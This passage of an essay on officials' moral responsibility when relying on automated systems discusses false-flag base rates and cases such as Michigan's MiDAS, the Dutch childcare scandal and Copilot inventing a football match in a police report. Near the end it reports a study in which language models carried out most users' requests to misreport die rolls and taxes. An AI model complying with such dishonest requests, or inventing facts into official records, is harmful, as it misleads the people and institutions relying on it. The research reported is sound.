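How the agency counts successes also matters. If it counts a flag as correct whenever a caseworker confirms it, and caseworkers confirm flags because they trust the system, the record will look excellent however often the system is wrong. A useful record requires an independent check of whether claimants really owed money, such as a full investigation of a random sample. It must also cover the current version of the system, since a supplier's update may change how the software behaves.

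The theory is less convincing as a test of blame than as a theory of knowledge. Suppose two agencies buy the same excellent system, one after testing it thoroughly and the other relying on the brochure. By the simplest reliabilist standard, caseworkers in both agencies have justified beliefs, because the beliefs come from the same reliable process. But the manager who relied on the brochure was merely lucky. Whether reliance was reasonable depends on what evidence of reliability the official had or could have obtained, as well as on whether the system was reliable. Most officials have to rely on whoever did the tests for that evidence, which is the kind of dependence Hardwig described.

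### Accreditation, assurances and secrecy

Officials often know only that a system is accredited. In Baum and colleagues' hiring story, this was enough to excuse Herbert for trusting a biased system. In practice, whether accreditation is enough depends on what the accrediting body examined. A certificate for data security is no evidence that the system's flags are accurate, and a certificate for accuracy may cover an earlier version or claimants in another country. A caseworker can hardly be expected to look into this, and the agency's approval is probably reason enough for her to trust the system until something seems wrong. The authorising official, however, can ask for the test report behind the certificate.

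A vendor's assurance is weaker evidence, because the vendor wants to sell the system. It still has some value, since the vendor knows the product well and may lose future contracts if it exaggerates. But even an honest vendor may have tested the product on tidier files than the agency has. An offer to pay for any mistakes might show that the vendor is confident, but the mistakes could still be common.

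Trade secrecy and opacity both prevent an official from seeing how a system works. Perhaps nobody can explain a particular result from an opaque system, whereas somebody may be able to explain one from a secret system but refuses to. An agency can still test either kind of system. Its staff can work out the right answers for several hundred files, run the files through the system, and count the errors. Secrecy does more damage when the contract forbids such tests, or when officials treat it as a reason not to try.

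Houston's school district used a private company's software to score its teachers, and the company kept its method secret even from the district. In a lawsuit before a federal court in 2017, the district acknowledged that it did not check the scores or pay anyone else to check them. Its officials therefore had little evidence that the scores were right beyond the company's assurances. The secrecy might explain why they didn't know how the scores worked, but it doesn't explain why they didn't find out whether the scores were right.

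Weak evaluation is still a problem with newer tools. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, studied language model tools that transcribe social workers' conversations and draft their records. According to *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* in Local Government Lawyer, the institute's report described current approaches to ethics and evaluation as "limited and light-touch", although the tools are spreading rapidly.

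### A football match that never took place

Language models pose a particular problem for officials who rely on them, because the models can produce false statements that look just like true ones. In one unusually well-documented case, Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, which advises the city council on safety at sports grounds, decided in October 2025 that fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend a match at Aston Villa the following month. West Midlands Police had recommended the ban, largely because of disorder around the club's match in Amsterdam a year earlier.

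After public criticism, the group arranged to reconsider the matter on 24 October, and its chair asked the police for a written report. The report mentioned a November 2023 match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham United that never took place. According to the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the reference came from Microsoft Copilot, and its use appears to have been unauthorised. The committee also found that some of the police's claims about Amsterdam came from Copilot, including some in a letter the police sent to the group six days before the ban.

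The invented match can't have caused the original decision, because it appeared in writing eight days later. In *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026), Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, also attributes the strength of the police's recommendation partly to confirmation bias. For example, the report of 24 October stated that Maccabi fans had thrown innocent people into the river, but the Dutch police told Cooke that somebody, apparently from a pro-Palestinian group, had thrown one Maccabi supporter into a canal. Officers who already saw the fans as unusually dangerous had little inclination to question that error, whatever its source.

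The police were not in an epistemic niche, because they had days to prepare the report, anybody can look up whether two clubs have played each other, and official Dutch accounts of the disorder were available. The force could have used its own intelligence structure to check what it sent to the group, but Cooke found that some of the material had not gone through that structure and that the officer in charge of intelligence had no part in preparing the report.

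The members of the Safety Advisory Group have a better excuse. They were reading a police document, and had good reason to believe that the police had grounds for what was in it. Even the chief constable did not know at first that Copilot was involved, so the group could hardly have known. Rooksby describes this difficulty, where an official can't tell whether a wrong entry came from a person or a computer.

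Still, the Home Affairs Committee criticised the group for not challenging the police enough, since the events in Amsterdam were a matter of public record. The group's chair had asked for a clearer rationale and "robust" information. These requests were sensible, but the police could appear to meet them by sending more detail, which a language model can supply in any amount.

In December 2025 the committee asked the chief constable whether the West Ham reference came from an AI search, and he said it did not. He repeated this in January and corrected it in writing six days later. The committee accepted that he had not meant to mislead it, because nobody had told him about Copilot. But others in the force knew by the time he gave evidence in January, and the committee wrote of his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

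He was relying on his colleagues rather than on the software. In October, he may have had no reason to doubt one line of a long report. But once a parliamentary committee had asked him about that line, he had a clear reason to find out where it came from, and a month to do so. The Independent Office for Police Conduct is investigating officers, staff and the former chief constable.

### Who could have noticed

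Canada's immigration department refused the application of a health scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing, according to the Toronto Star, as quoted in Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*. The department said her job did not match the work experience she had claimed, but a generative AI tool had invented that experience, which included wiring control circuits and building robot panels. The refusal letter stated that an officer had verified all the generated content and that generative AI had not made or recommended the decision. The department reopened the file after her lawyer asked it to reconsider, according to The Gleaner (2026).

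IRCC's official briefing note *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* says the department does not allow generative AI "in support of decision-making on client applications". But Alota's *AI is reshaping both sides of Canada's immigration fraud battle* reports that the department uses AI for administrative work, including generating summaries for officers. The distinction between administrative work and decision support is hard to maintain if an officer decides a case from the summary. Unlike Hardwig trusting physicists, the officer who refused the scientist could have read the application and needed no expertise to see that it described a different job. The statement that an officer had verified the content may also have done harm by giving anyone who later handled the file a reason not to check it.

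A social worker is even better placed to notice something a tool made up, because she took part in the conversation. Social Work Today reports that one told the Ada Lovelace Institute about a tool's summary that indicated suicidal thoughts the client had never mentioned. Whether social workers catch such mistakes depends partly on how long they spend checking. Some check a draft for an hour, while others, under extreme time pressure, skim it in minutes and paste it into the record, according to a summary of the study published by CASCAIDr (2026), a British community interest company that advises on social care law. If the false remark gets into the record, a colleague who takes over the case will find a signed note about suicidal thoughts and may have no way to tell that the client never spoke of them.

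## Knowing the effects of a decision

An official may understand what she is doing and have good reason to trust the system she uses without knowing how her decision affects people. A claimant who gets a wrongful debt notice may fall behind on rent, borrow at high interest, or pay money she doesn't owe. The official is aware of such a consequence if she believes that it will or might result from her act. As with John and the treadmill, there is disagreement about how precise this belief has to be and whether it is enough that she could have formed it.

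### How precise the foresight must be

Michael Zimmerman and Manuel Vargas think that to be responsible for a consequence, a person must foresee that specific consequence or be able to. John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini think it is enough that the person could foresee a consequence of the same general type. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their view as more intuitive, and gives the example of a teacher who doesn't prepare for class and then answers an important question wrongly. She could hardly have foreseen that question, but she could have foreseen misleading her students, and that seems enough to blame her.

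Vargas invented a case that challenges any requirement of foresight. Jeff, a schoolboy, turns himself into a jerk because jerks seem to do well with girls. Years later he has to lay off some employees and is rude and inconsiderate about it. Vargas thinks most people would blame Jeff for this, although as a boy he couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. Fischer and Tognazzini reply that he could have foreseen treating some people badly at some point. If a manager who approved a benefits system two years ago protests that she couldn't have foreseen a particular claimant's bankruptcy, they could similarly reply that she could have foreseen the system harming some claimants.

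The general view needs a limit, however, because anyone who acts can foresee "causing something bad". A manager who approves a benefits system knows that it will make mistakes, as people do. If that knowledge were enough, a manager who approved an excellent system would have foreseen the same thing as one who approved a terrible system.

It seems better to ask whether what the official foresaw gave her a reason to decide differently. Many writers already require something like this, since they hold that a person must foresee that her act makes the harm more likely, whereas Zimmerman requires only that she believe the harm has some probability. A manager has little reason to hesitate if she foresees only that some notices will be wrong, but she has a strong reason if she foresees that three in four will go to people who owe nothing.

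### Whether it is enough that she could have foreseen it

Zimmerman also requires that the person actually foresaw the effect, while Fischer and Tognazzini, like many others, require only that it was reasonably foreseeable. The difference matters in a government office because a manager who never asks how many flags are false may not foresee any false debts. Zimmerman could still blame her for not asking, but only if she knew at the time that she ought to ask.

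Daniel Miller argued in 2017 that many philosophers cannot consistently say that responsibility for a consequence requires only that the person could have foreseen it, not that she did. They accept that a person is not to blame for what she does out of blameless ignorance. If that holds for acts, it should hold for their consequences. But a person can blamelessly fail to foresee something she could have foreseen. She would then be to blame for a consequence that her ignorance should excuse.

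The answer depends on what "reasonably foreseeable" means. If it means only that the person had the information needed to work out the consequence, Miller is right, and the next example shows how easily someone could have that information and blamelessly miss the consequence. If it means that one could fairly expect her to work it out, given her job, training and time, then missing it is usually a fault and the inconsistency largely disappears. In this second sense, the same harm can be foreseeable for a manager but not for a caseworker.

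### What a flag is worth

Suppose the agency runs its system on 10,000 claims, of which 2% contain an overpayment. The system catches 80% of the overpaid claims and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overpaid | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Not overpaid | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 650 flags are right, or about 25%. In general, if b is the share of claims with an overpayment, h the share of those that the system catches, and f the share of the other claims that it wrongly flags, then

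share of flags that are right = hb / (hb + f(1 − b))

The share of correct flags is low because so few claims contain an overpayment that 5% of the claims without one is a larger number than 80% of the claims with one. If 20% of claims contained an overpayment, the same system would produce 1,600 correct flags and 400 false ones, so 80% of its flags would be right. An agency therefore can't assume that a system's flags will be right as often on its own claims as they were elsewhere.

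A caseworker may have heard only that the system is accurate. This is true in the sense that it gives the right result for 9,470 of the 10,000 claims, and the supplier could honestly advertise 95% accuracy, but a program that never flagged anybody would be 98% accurate. If she knows only that the system is accurate, she can foresee that an occasional notice will be wrong, but not much else.

Knowing the 5% figure may not help her. She can easily misread "the system flags 5% of the claims that are in order" as "5% of the flags are wrong". If she gets forty flags a day, she will then expect two of them to be false, when in fact about thirty are. On the general view she has foreseen the type of harm, because she knows that a notice may reach a person who owes nothing. But she has underestimated its likelihood by a factor of fifteen, and she relied on that estimate when deciding how carefully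 to check. To correct it she would need the other two figures and the formula. Few people would blame her for not working this out between files, though it is fair to expect it of whoever approved the system.

If somebody tells her the 25% figure, she knows before she opens a file that the claimant probably owes nothing. The file may change this, for example if a payslip from an undeclared job makes the overpayment nearly certain. But if she confirms the flag without opening the file, she sends a demand she has reason to think is false. The section on knowing that one could decide otherwise covers how much this adds to her blame.

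### Victims whom nobody can name

If caseworkers confirm every flag, the authorising official can foresee about 490 wrongful notices. If the errors are independent, the total will almost certainly fall between 430 and 550. She can be much surer of this than a caseworker can be about a single file, but she can't name any of the people who will get a notice.

Suppose Ruth is one of the people who got a wrongful notice. She owed nothing, so her chance of a false flag was only 5%. The manager never believed that she would get one, and had probably never heard of her. On a strict reading of the specific view, the manager therefore did not foresee what happened to her. Yet not knowing who would be harmed sounds like a worthless excuse, because somebody who leaves a poisoned bottle on a supermarket shelf is to blame for the death of whoever buys it.

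Zimmerman may be able to avoid this result, since he requires only a belief in some probability, and the manager could have had that belief about everyone on the list. The case poses no difficulty for Fischer and Tognazzini, because a wrongful notice to a claimant is the type of consequence the manager foresaw.

The manager may have a better defence. Any method of finding overpayments will produce some false demands, and perhaps the old one produced 700 from the same number of claims. If so, her approval lowered the risk for claimants as a group. It may still have raised the risk for Ruth, whom the old method might have left alone. The manager can foresee this too, at least roughly, if the people the new system wrongly flags have something in common, such as several irregular jobs. The next section considers whether she sees anything wrong in moving the burden onto them.

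### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system called MiDAS to look for fraud and, in most cases, to decide who had committed it. According to a dissenting judge in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, a 2023 federal appeal, the system compared benefit records with people's quarterly wages, which it spread evenly over the quarter's thirteen weeks. Someone who drew benefits in January and earned $1,300 in March would therefore appear to have earned $100 a week in January.

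The system then sent the claimant a questionnaire that did not mention fraud. It asked why she had believed she was entitled to benefits and offered eight answers. If she chose "I needed the money", or did not reply within ten days, the system recorded a finding of fraud. The agency then demanded the benefits back, plus interest and a penalty of four times the amount.

The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed, and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). It reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings the computer had made on its own, and 44% of the other 22,589, in which the computer had referred the case to an investigator. The better-known figure of 93%, which Gilman (2026) repeats in *Code and Consequences*, comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases, as Michigan Public's *State review*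 (2016) reported.

These percentages don't measure the same thing as the false flags in the benefits example. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. For those people the debt was at least partly real, but the accusation and the penalty were wrong.

The 44% is striking because an investigator was supposed to have looked at those cases. According to an interim report on them, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the original finding had relied on averaged wages in 72% of the reversals up to that point. A likely explanation is that the investigators used the same bad evidence as the computer.

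Officials could have foreseen part of this before they switched the system on. People claim unemployment benefits and then find work, often in the middle of a quarter, so averaging was bound to attribute wages to honest claimants for weeks when they had none. Thinking through one ordinary claimant's case would have shown this. (Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged income in much the same way.) A consulting firm, CSG, had recommended averaging where neither the employer nor the claimant supplied credible figures. In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan considered the wrongful decisions foreseeable given CSG's advice, although the agency had the final say. The court was reading the evidence in the claimants' favour, as it had to at that stage.

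The scale of the harm was harder to foresee, but the signs accumulated. Appeals waiting for a judge passed 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016). Judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that reached them. In August 2015 the agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, turned off the automatic findings because staff had told her that the system was finding fraud too often. By late September, staff had re-examined 7,328 cases that the agency had pulled back from the judges and had confirmed fraud in 8%, as FOX 17 reported in *Thousands of unemployment cases reviewed; 8% affirmed as fraud* (2015). That check took only weeks, and the agency could have done a smaller one in 2014.

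Moffett-Massey became director in April 2014, when the system was already running, and received an update on it every week or two. She testified that she had been unaware of any "issues" with it. Stephen Geskey, who headed the policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the rules for finding fraud, but the district court could not tell whether he had told her or her predecessor. Another official testified that he and Geskey had looked into a complaint that the system treated all overpayments as fraud, and had found that it did not.

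If the director's testimony is accurate, then under Zimmerman's view she would not be directly to blame for the false findings until her staff spoke up. She would be harder to excuse under the foreseeability view, because she had the authority to order a check and the growing pile of appeals gave her a reason to. The majority in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* granted her and Geskey immunity from the four remaining claims because no earlier case had clearly established that the agency's notices to these claimants were unlawful, so the ruling doesn't settle what she should have foreseen.

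### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

Amsterdam tried to learn the effects of its Smart Check system before relying on it. According to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the system used fifteen data points to pick out social assistance applications that might need further investigation, and an employee then checked those applications. Lighthouse Reports explains that Smart Check was meant to replace a first screening by staff.

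The city revised the model after tests showed that it was biased, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025). It then tried the model on real applications from April to August 2023. The city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the model seemed to do better than the old method and produced fewer false flags, but that the city could not determine whether it discriminated. The Rainforest Journalism Fund, however, states that some biases remained, including one against women, and that this led the city to scrap the system.

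Both accounts could be right, because small pilots often produce differences that are hard to interpret. Suppose a pilot covers equal numbers of men and women and produces 50 false flags, 30 of them on women. A fair system would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. If full use produced 500 false flags, 300 of them on women, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, but 500 people would already have faced a needless investigation.

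An agency can't always find out about a harm without causing some of it. Tests on past cases avoid this problem, but in Amsterdam they did not establish how the revised model would treat new applicants. Guo and Geiger (2025), in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, quote a critic who objected to trying the algorithm "on real people" at all. According to the Pulitzer Center's copy of the article, Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had hoped it would remove bias from the city's benefits system.

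Amsterdam's officials did not foresee what would happen any better than Michigan's did, but they decided in advance to measure false flags and bias, and they stopped when the results weren't good enough. If the model really produced fewer false flags, stopping means that some applicants now face investigations they would have avoided with the model. The old screening may also be biased, so the city would need to measure that too before it could know whether women are better off without the model.

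### Why officials seldom learn what happened

Officials in a benefits agency are often the last to hear about their own mistakes. Appeals can reveal mistakes, but few people appeal. In Michigan, people appealed 4,955 fraud findings, about 7% of the total, and left 62,784 unappealed. People who appeal probably have stronger cases than the rest, so an agency that keeps losing appeals can attribute its losses to that difference. In Michigan that explanation would have been mostly wrong, since the agency later reversed 85% of the computer's findings that nobody had appealed. Gilman also points out that individual hearings are a poor way to deal with systemic harm. A judge can correct one claimant's record without anybody at the agency noticing that thousands of others contain the same mistake.

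People who don't contest a decision may not know about it. MiDAS searched up to six years back and sent its letters to whatever address was on file. Thousands came back undelivered, according to the dissent in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, and the agency did not follow them up. State auditors found that more than 90% of calls to the number on the fraud notices went unanswered. The system also treated a failure to respond as grounds for a finding of fraud, so someone who had moved and never saw the questionnaire looked much the same in the agency's records as someone who had avoided answering it.

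The harm also tends to appear in a different office from the one that made the decision. One plaintiff learned of a debt of nearly $7,000 when the agency intercepted her federal tax refund, about eighteen months after the decision. When people rang the agency's collection unit to dispute a finding, staff told them to hang up and call customer service, because the agency did not transfer calls between its freephone lines. The head of that unit testified that she knew nothing of the reported error rate, and she had no power to stop collections. The unit that handled claimants' bankruptcies had no procedure for checking whether a fraud finding was valid. More than a thousand people went bankrupt, according to Gilman. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) notes that claimants waited almost nine years for a $20 million settlement, and the director had left long before then.

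Some of the news that reaches officials is misleadingly good. When a claimant pays a debt she doesn't owe, her payment appears in the accounts as a recovered overpayment. Michigan's fund for penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public, and the legislature took $10 million of it to help balance the budget. A manager who saw only that total could easily have thought the system was a success.

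The random checks needed for a useful track record don't have to be large. By checking 200 randomly chosen flags, an agency can estimate the share that are right to within about six percentage points. In the benefits example, its estimate would probably fall between 19% and 31%, precise enough to show that most of the notices are wrong. The agency should include people who never replied, and try to reach them by some means other than another letter to the same address. A second sample, of claims the system did not flag, would show how many overpayments it misses. The agency would need larger samples to compare men with women, or people who have one job with people who have three.

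Caseworkers, like managers, need to know the results. If the agency told each caseworker which of her confirmed flags had later turned out to be false, she would learn roughly how reliable a flag is, and she might also notice which kinds of file she tends to misjudge. Counts of returned letters and unanswered calls would help a manager see that silence doesn't mean agreement. Effects outside the agency, such as evictions, are harder to trace. But Michigan already had staff who handled claimants' bankruptcies, and they could have counted how many of those claimants owed money because of a fraud finding.

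## Knowing that the effects matter morally

An official can know what a decision will do to people and still see nothing wrong with it. Suppose the manager in the benefits agency learns that her new system sends fewer wrongful notices than the old method, but that most of them now go to people with several irregular jobs. She thinks only the total matters, so she approves the system. If she is wrong, her mistake is a moral one that further testing of the system would not have corrected.

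As with John and the treadmill, philosophers disagree about whether, to be responsible, the manager must believe that her act is wrong (*de dicto* awareness) or need only know about the features that make it wrong (*de re* awareness). If shifting the burden onto people with irregular jobs is wrong, she has only *de re* awareness.

Gideon Rosen, Michael Zimmerman and Paulina Sliwa think blame requires *de dicto* awareness, while Elizabeth Harman and Matthew Talbert think *de re* awareness is enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who thinks her act is wrong in some respect but justified overall does not meet the stricter *de dicto* requirement. A caseworker who accepts some false debts in order to catch fraud would then not be directly to blame. Alexander Guerrero takes a position in between. He thinks a person can be to blame if she realises that her act might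 well be wrong and does it anyway. On his view, a manager who has doubts about the effects on people with irregular jobs, but signs without resolving them, could be to blame.

### Whether moral ignorance excuses

According to Rosen's parity thesis, blameless ignorance of morality excuses people just as blameless ignorance of the facts does. Suppose John knows that Mary is on the treadmill and will fall, but he grew up in a society where everyone taught him that men may hurt women who threaten their manhood. If he is not at fault for believing this, according to Rosen he is not to blame for her broken arm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the same reasoning to the German policemen who shot Jewish women and children at Józefów in 1942. If they did not know they were doing wrong, they were to blame only if they were at fault for not knowing.

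Rosen and Neil Levy defend this view by asking what we can reasonably expect of people. Someone who sees no reason against an act could avoid it only by luck, and it seems unfair to blame him for not being lucky.

Harman and Talbert reject the parity thesis because they think blame depends on the quality of a person's will, an idea they take from P. F. Strawson. On this view, a person is to blame for an act that shows a lack of proper regard for other people's interests. An ancient slaveholder who beats a slave shows this lack of regard, even if nobody he ever met doubted that slavery was permissible. Harman adds that a person can be directly to blame for a mistaken moral belief, because the belief itself may show too little concern for others.

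Nomy Arpaly goes further and does not require even *de re* awareness. In her main example, which concerns praise, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is stealing from Jim's owner. Arpaly thinks Huck deserves praise because he is responding to Jim's humanity, even though he can't put this into words. Sliwa disagrees. She thinks people deserve moral praise only for doing the right thing intentionally, and Huck doesn't know that helping Jim is right.

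The main objection to the quality-of-will view is that it blames people who could not reasonably have done better. Talbert accepts that it does, and sees nothing unfair in blaming someone who has knowingly and deliberately hurt us. The two sides may partly mean different things by "blame". If blame means that a person deserves harsh treatment, it seems unfair unless he had a reasonable chance to avoid the wrong, but that chance matters less if blame is a response to the attitude he showed. A claimant could then be right to resent a caseworker who regards people like her as cheats, even though it would be unfair for the agency to discipline the caseworker for an attitude the agency had taught.

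The dispute probably matters less for officials than for slaveholders. An official works under laws that require equal treatment, and claimants, colleagues and judges often tell her when something seems unjust. Blameless ignorance is hard to maintain under those conditions. But the quality-of-will view can lead to hasty blame in an office. A caseworker who spends two minutes on a file may seem not to care about the claimant, when she cares a good deal and has forty files to clear.

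### What a score doesn't show

If a caseworker doesn't know about the features that make her action wrong, Harman and Talbert excuse her, as Rosen would. This often happens when she uses scores. If a score relies on a stand-in for a protected characteristic, such as the postcode in the earlier hiring example, she may not know that she is discriminating. She may also be unaware of wrong-making features because of the threshold, the score above which the system flags a claim.

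In the earlier example, the system flagged 160 overpaid claims and 490 claims that were in order, out of 10,000. Suppose that with a higher threshold it would catch only 100 of the overpaid claims but wrongly flag only 98. By choosing the lower threshold, the agency catches 60 more overpayments and wrongly flags 392 more people, or between six and seven for each extra overpayment caught. Whether that is acceptable is a moral question that officials can't answer from the data.

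A simple formula shows what the choice involves. Let p be the probability that a claim contains an overpayment, M the badness of missing one, and F the badness of a false flag. Flagging the claim has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of pM. So it is better to flag the claim only if

p > F / (F + M)

An agency that flags every claim with more than a 10% probability of overpayment treats a missed overpayment as nine times as bad as a false flag. If it thinks a false flag is four times as bad as a missed overpayment, it should flag only claims with a probability above 80%.

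Few agencies are likely to choose their thresholds this way. An analyst may pick the score that produces as many flags as the staff can handle, in which case nobody has decided how many innocent people it is acceptable to trouble. The caseworker sees only that the system flagged the claim and may take this for a finding of fact, so she has a good excuse for missing the value judgement behind it. The manager has a weaker excuse, because she can ask for the results at two or three different thresholds. Once she has them, she knows the trade-off she is making, and any remaining mistake is a moral one.

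### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands pays parents a childcare benefit in advance and settles the exact amount later. In about 2009, the tax authority's benefits service began checking the payments. It interpreted the law to mean that parents who could not account for all their childcare costs were entitled to none of the benefit and had to repay all of it. *Blind voor mens en recht* (Tweede Kamer, 2024), the report of an inquiry by the lower house of parliament, calls this the all-or-nothing approach.

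In an early case from 2011, parents had received €60,000 and could account for only €1,600. But the service applied the same rule to parents who had made small mistakes. Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2024), in which the inquiry committee answered questions about its report, lists errors that led to full repayment, including a missing signature, a wrong date of birth and an incorrect hourly rate. One couple testified that their troubles began when they declared half an hour too much, after declaring too little the month before. Some families had to repay more than €100,000, although they had spent most of the money on childcare.

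The service also used a risk model, developed by the consultancy Deloitte, to choose which applications its staff should check by hand. Not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score, although people don't need to be Dutch to receive the benefit. The model also used the "age" of the applicant's citizen service number to work out how long they had lived in the country. The committee calls this a proxy for a migration background. Nobody had tested beforehand whether the model's risk indicators were statistically related to fraud or error.

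The service also had a procedure for selecting applications that combined a high benefit with a high risk. In the group it ranked highest, 82% of households had an income below €20,000, compared with 7% of the rest, and 21% of applicants were not Dutch, compared with less than 5%. This gap exists partly because people with low incomes receive the largest benefits, but the government admitted in 2021 that it could not rule out bias. That year the data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million for the service's unlawful use of nationality data and called the use of nationality in the risk model discriminatory.

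The model only helped decide whom to check. The recovery rule caused most of the financial damage, and the service also applied it to people it had found in other ways. In 2014, for example, the service suspected fraud among 232 parents who used the same childminding agency. It stopped almost all their benefits and demanded back what it had paid them since 2012, without telling them which documents were missing or wrong. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer in the service, advised in a memo that it had acted wrongly in this case and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow this advice, and parliament did not see the memo until 2020. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. In its response to the later inquiry, the Dutch cabinet recalled that its predecessor had spoken of a "deep sense of shame".

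The inquiry concluded that the cabinet and parliament had failed, the service had acted unlawfully, and the courts had not protected people. It looked more for explanations than for culprits, but it insisted that the events resulted from what individuals did or failed to do and were not a natural phenomenon. The three groups differed in how much they knew.

The committee did not investigate why officials used nationality, so it could not establish whether anyone meant to treat foreigners differently. The people who built and ran the model knew that it used nationality, and may have thought of it as one more useful fact about an application. The committee found that people at every level lacked knowledge of the law on personal data. That would be closer to moral than factual ignorance, because they knew what they were doing but didn't see what was wrong with it. A caseworker who received a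 file the model had selected may not even have known that nationality played a part.

Officials must have known the main facts about the repayments, since they set the amounts. The committee found that at least some employees knew how serious it was to deny people a payment plan, and thought "fraudsters" deserved it. They were mistaken both because many of these people were not fraudsters, as officials could often have seen from the file, and because even a real fraudster might not deserve a debt for life. In 2015 an employee told a newspaper that if such a person won the lottery or inherited money, the service would collect at once.

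The head of the service, Gerard Blankestijn, kept to the all-or-nothing approach despite serious internal objections. He testified that this was partly because the service felt bound by the highest court's rulings. The social affairs ministry had also refused to let it depart from the approach. If he thought the approach was unjust but believed he had no choice, he was morally aware, and his defence is that he lacked alternatives. The managers who received Palmen's memo could no longer plead that nobody had pointed out the wrong. On Rosen's view, they might still have an excuse if they sincerely disagreed with her, but on Guerrero's view, being seriously unsure whether she was right would be enough to make them responsible for carrying on.

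The highest court for these cases, a division of the Council of State, upheld the approach until October 2019, but it lacked some facts. Officials told the judges that parents could get a personal payment plan and would owe nothing more after 24 months. But parents whom the service accused of intent or gross negligence could not get one, and the service often deducted debts from people's other benefits. The court's president, Bart Jan van Ettekoven, testified that the service's account differed from what turned out to be happening.

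This excuses the judges for misjudging how the service would collect the debts. It does much less to excuse them for the rule itself, because they could see from the cases in front of them that parents were repaying everything over smaller and smaller errors. The district court in Rotterdam departed from the rule several times, and the higher court overturned it each time. Lower-court judges also raised the problem at an informal meeting. The law was still the same when the higher court changed its mind in 2019, so the committee inferred that a milder reading had always been possible.

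The judges and the service also seem to have each thought that the other was responsible for the moral decision. The service treated the rulings as settling what the law required of it, while van Ettekoven and a Rotterdam judge, Roeland Cooijmans, both testified that the service had been free to be more lenient. An official or judge in that position can see that a decision is harsh without thinking that it is hers to justify.

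Members of parliament had a clear warning at the start, when another division of the Council of State urged the government to put a general hardship clause into the law so that officials could make exceptions. Members asked about the law's weak points, but an amendment to add the clause never came to a vote, and both houses passed the law without it. Members can hardly say that the danger never occurred to them. Ministers later often wrongly reassured the members who raised problems, so those members lacked facts. The Tweede Kamer inquiry also blames members for pressing ministers to be tougher on fraud, though it acknowledges that the scandal came out because a few members and some journalists persisted.

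Other people in the same country and period saw the problem, which is some evidence against a claim of blameless moral ignorance. The Rotterdam judges were among them. In 2014, the highest court for social security cases also ruled against the harsh penalties of a separate benefit fraud law, less than two years after that law took effect. Several municipalities had already found ways to make exceptions under it.

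### Delegation and dishonesty

Some psychologists suspect that people act less morally when they delegate a task, because they can get a bad result without admitting to themselves that they chose it. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested this with machines. In its first main experiment, 597 people each had ten die rolls to report and earned one cent per point reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves. The others instructed a machine to do it by writing a rule for each possible roll, choosing a set of example reports for the machine to learn from, or setting a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

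| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| By writing rules | about 75% |
| By choosing examples | about 50% |
| By setting a goal on a dial | about 15% |

A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave similar results among those who did. The differences are very large for this kind of research, but they depend heavily on how people give instructions. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and they did not clearly ask for more of it from machines than from people. In a similar task about paying tax, participants intended to have 83% of their income declared when instructing machines and 85% when instructing people. So moral restraint seems to weaken mainly when someone can ask for an outcome without describing how to achieve it, which is also possible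 with a human subordinate.

Köbis and colleagues also found that human agents fully carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests to cheat, although refusing cost them money. Four language models carried out about 95% of the requests in the die task and 60% in the tax task. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the user's instructions reduced the models' compliance considerably. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and the newest ones might refuse more often.

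These results apply only partly to officials. The participants lied for their own profit, whereas a caseworker usually earns nothing from a false debt and doesn't instruct the system. The authorising official is closer to the participants, especially if she sets a savings target and leaves others to find the savings. The Dutch benefits service had agreed to bring in €25 million a year by fighting fraud. When it was going to fall short, it intensively checked another 2,000 recipients, using staff from the department that handled objections. Nobody needed to give an order to pursue parents over missing signatures. The experiments make it plausible that a target like this weakens restraint, but they didn't test officials, who also have to answer to colleagues, auditors and courts.

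Human agents' refusals may matter more for government. A caseworker sometimes refuses an unjust instruction, and an agency that replaces her with software loses that check.

### Discretion and indifference

Vredenburgh (2023), in *AI and bureaucratic discretion*, makes a related argument about the moral dispositions of officials. Vredenburgh thinks AI in government often resembles an indifferent street-level bureaucrat, meaning an official who applies policy to individual members of the public. Many writers instead treat it as a neutral tool or compare it to a policymaker with values. Vredenburgh's comparison doesn't require software to have feelings, because a system that treats a widow's late form like any other has the same effect on her as an official who doesn't care why it was late.

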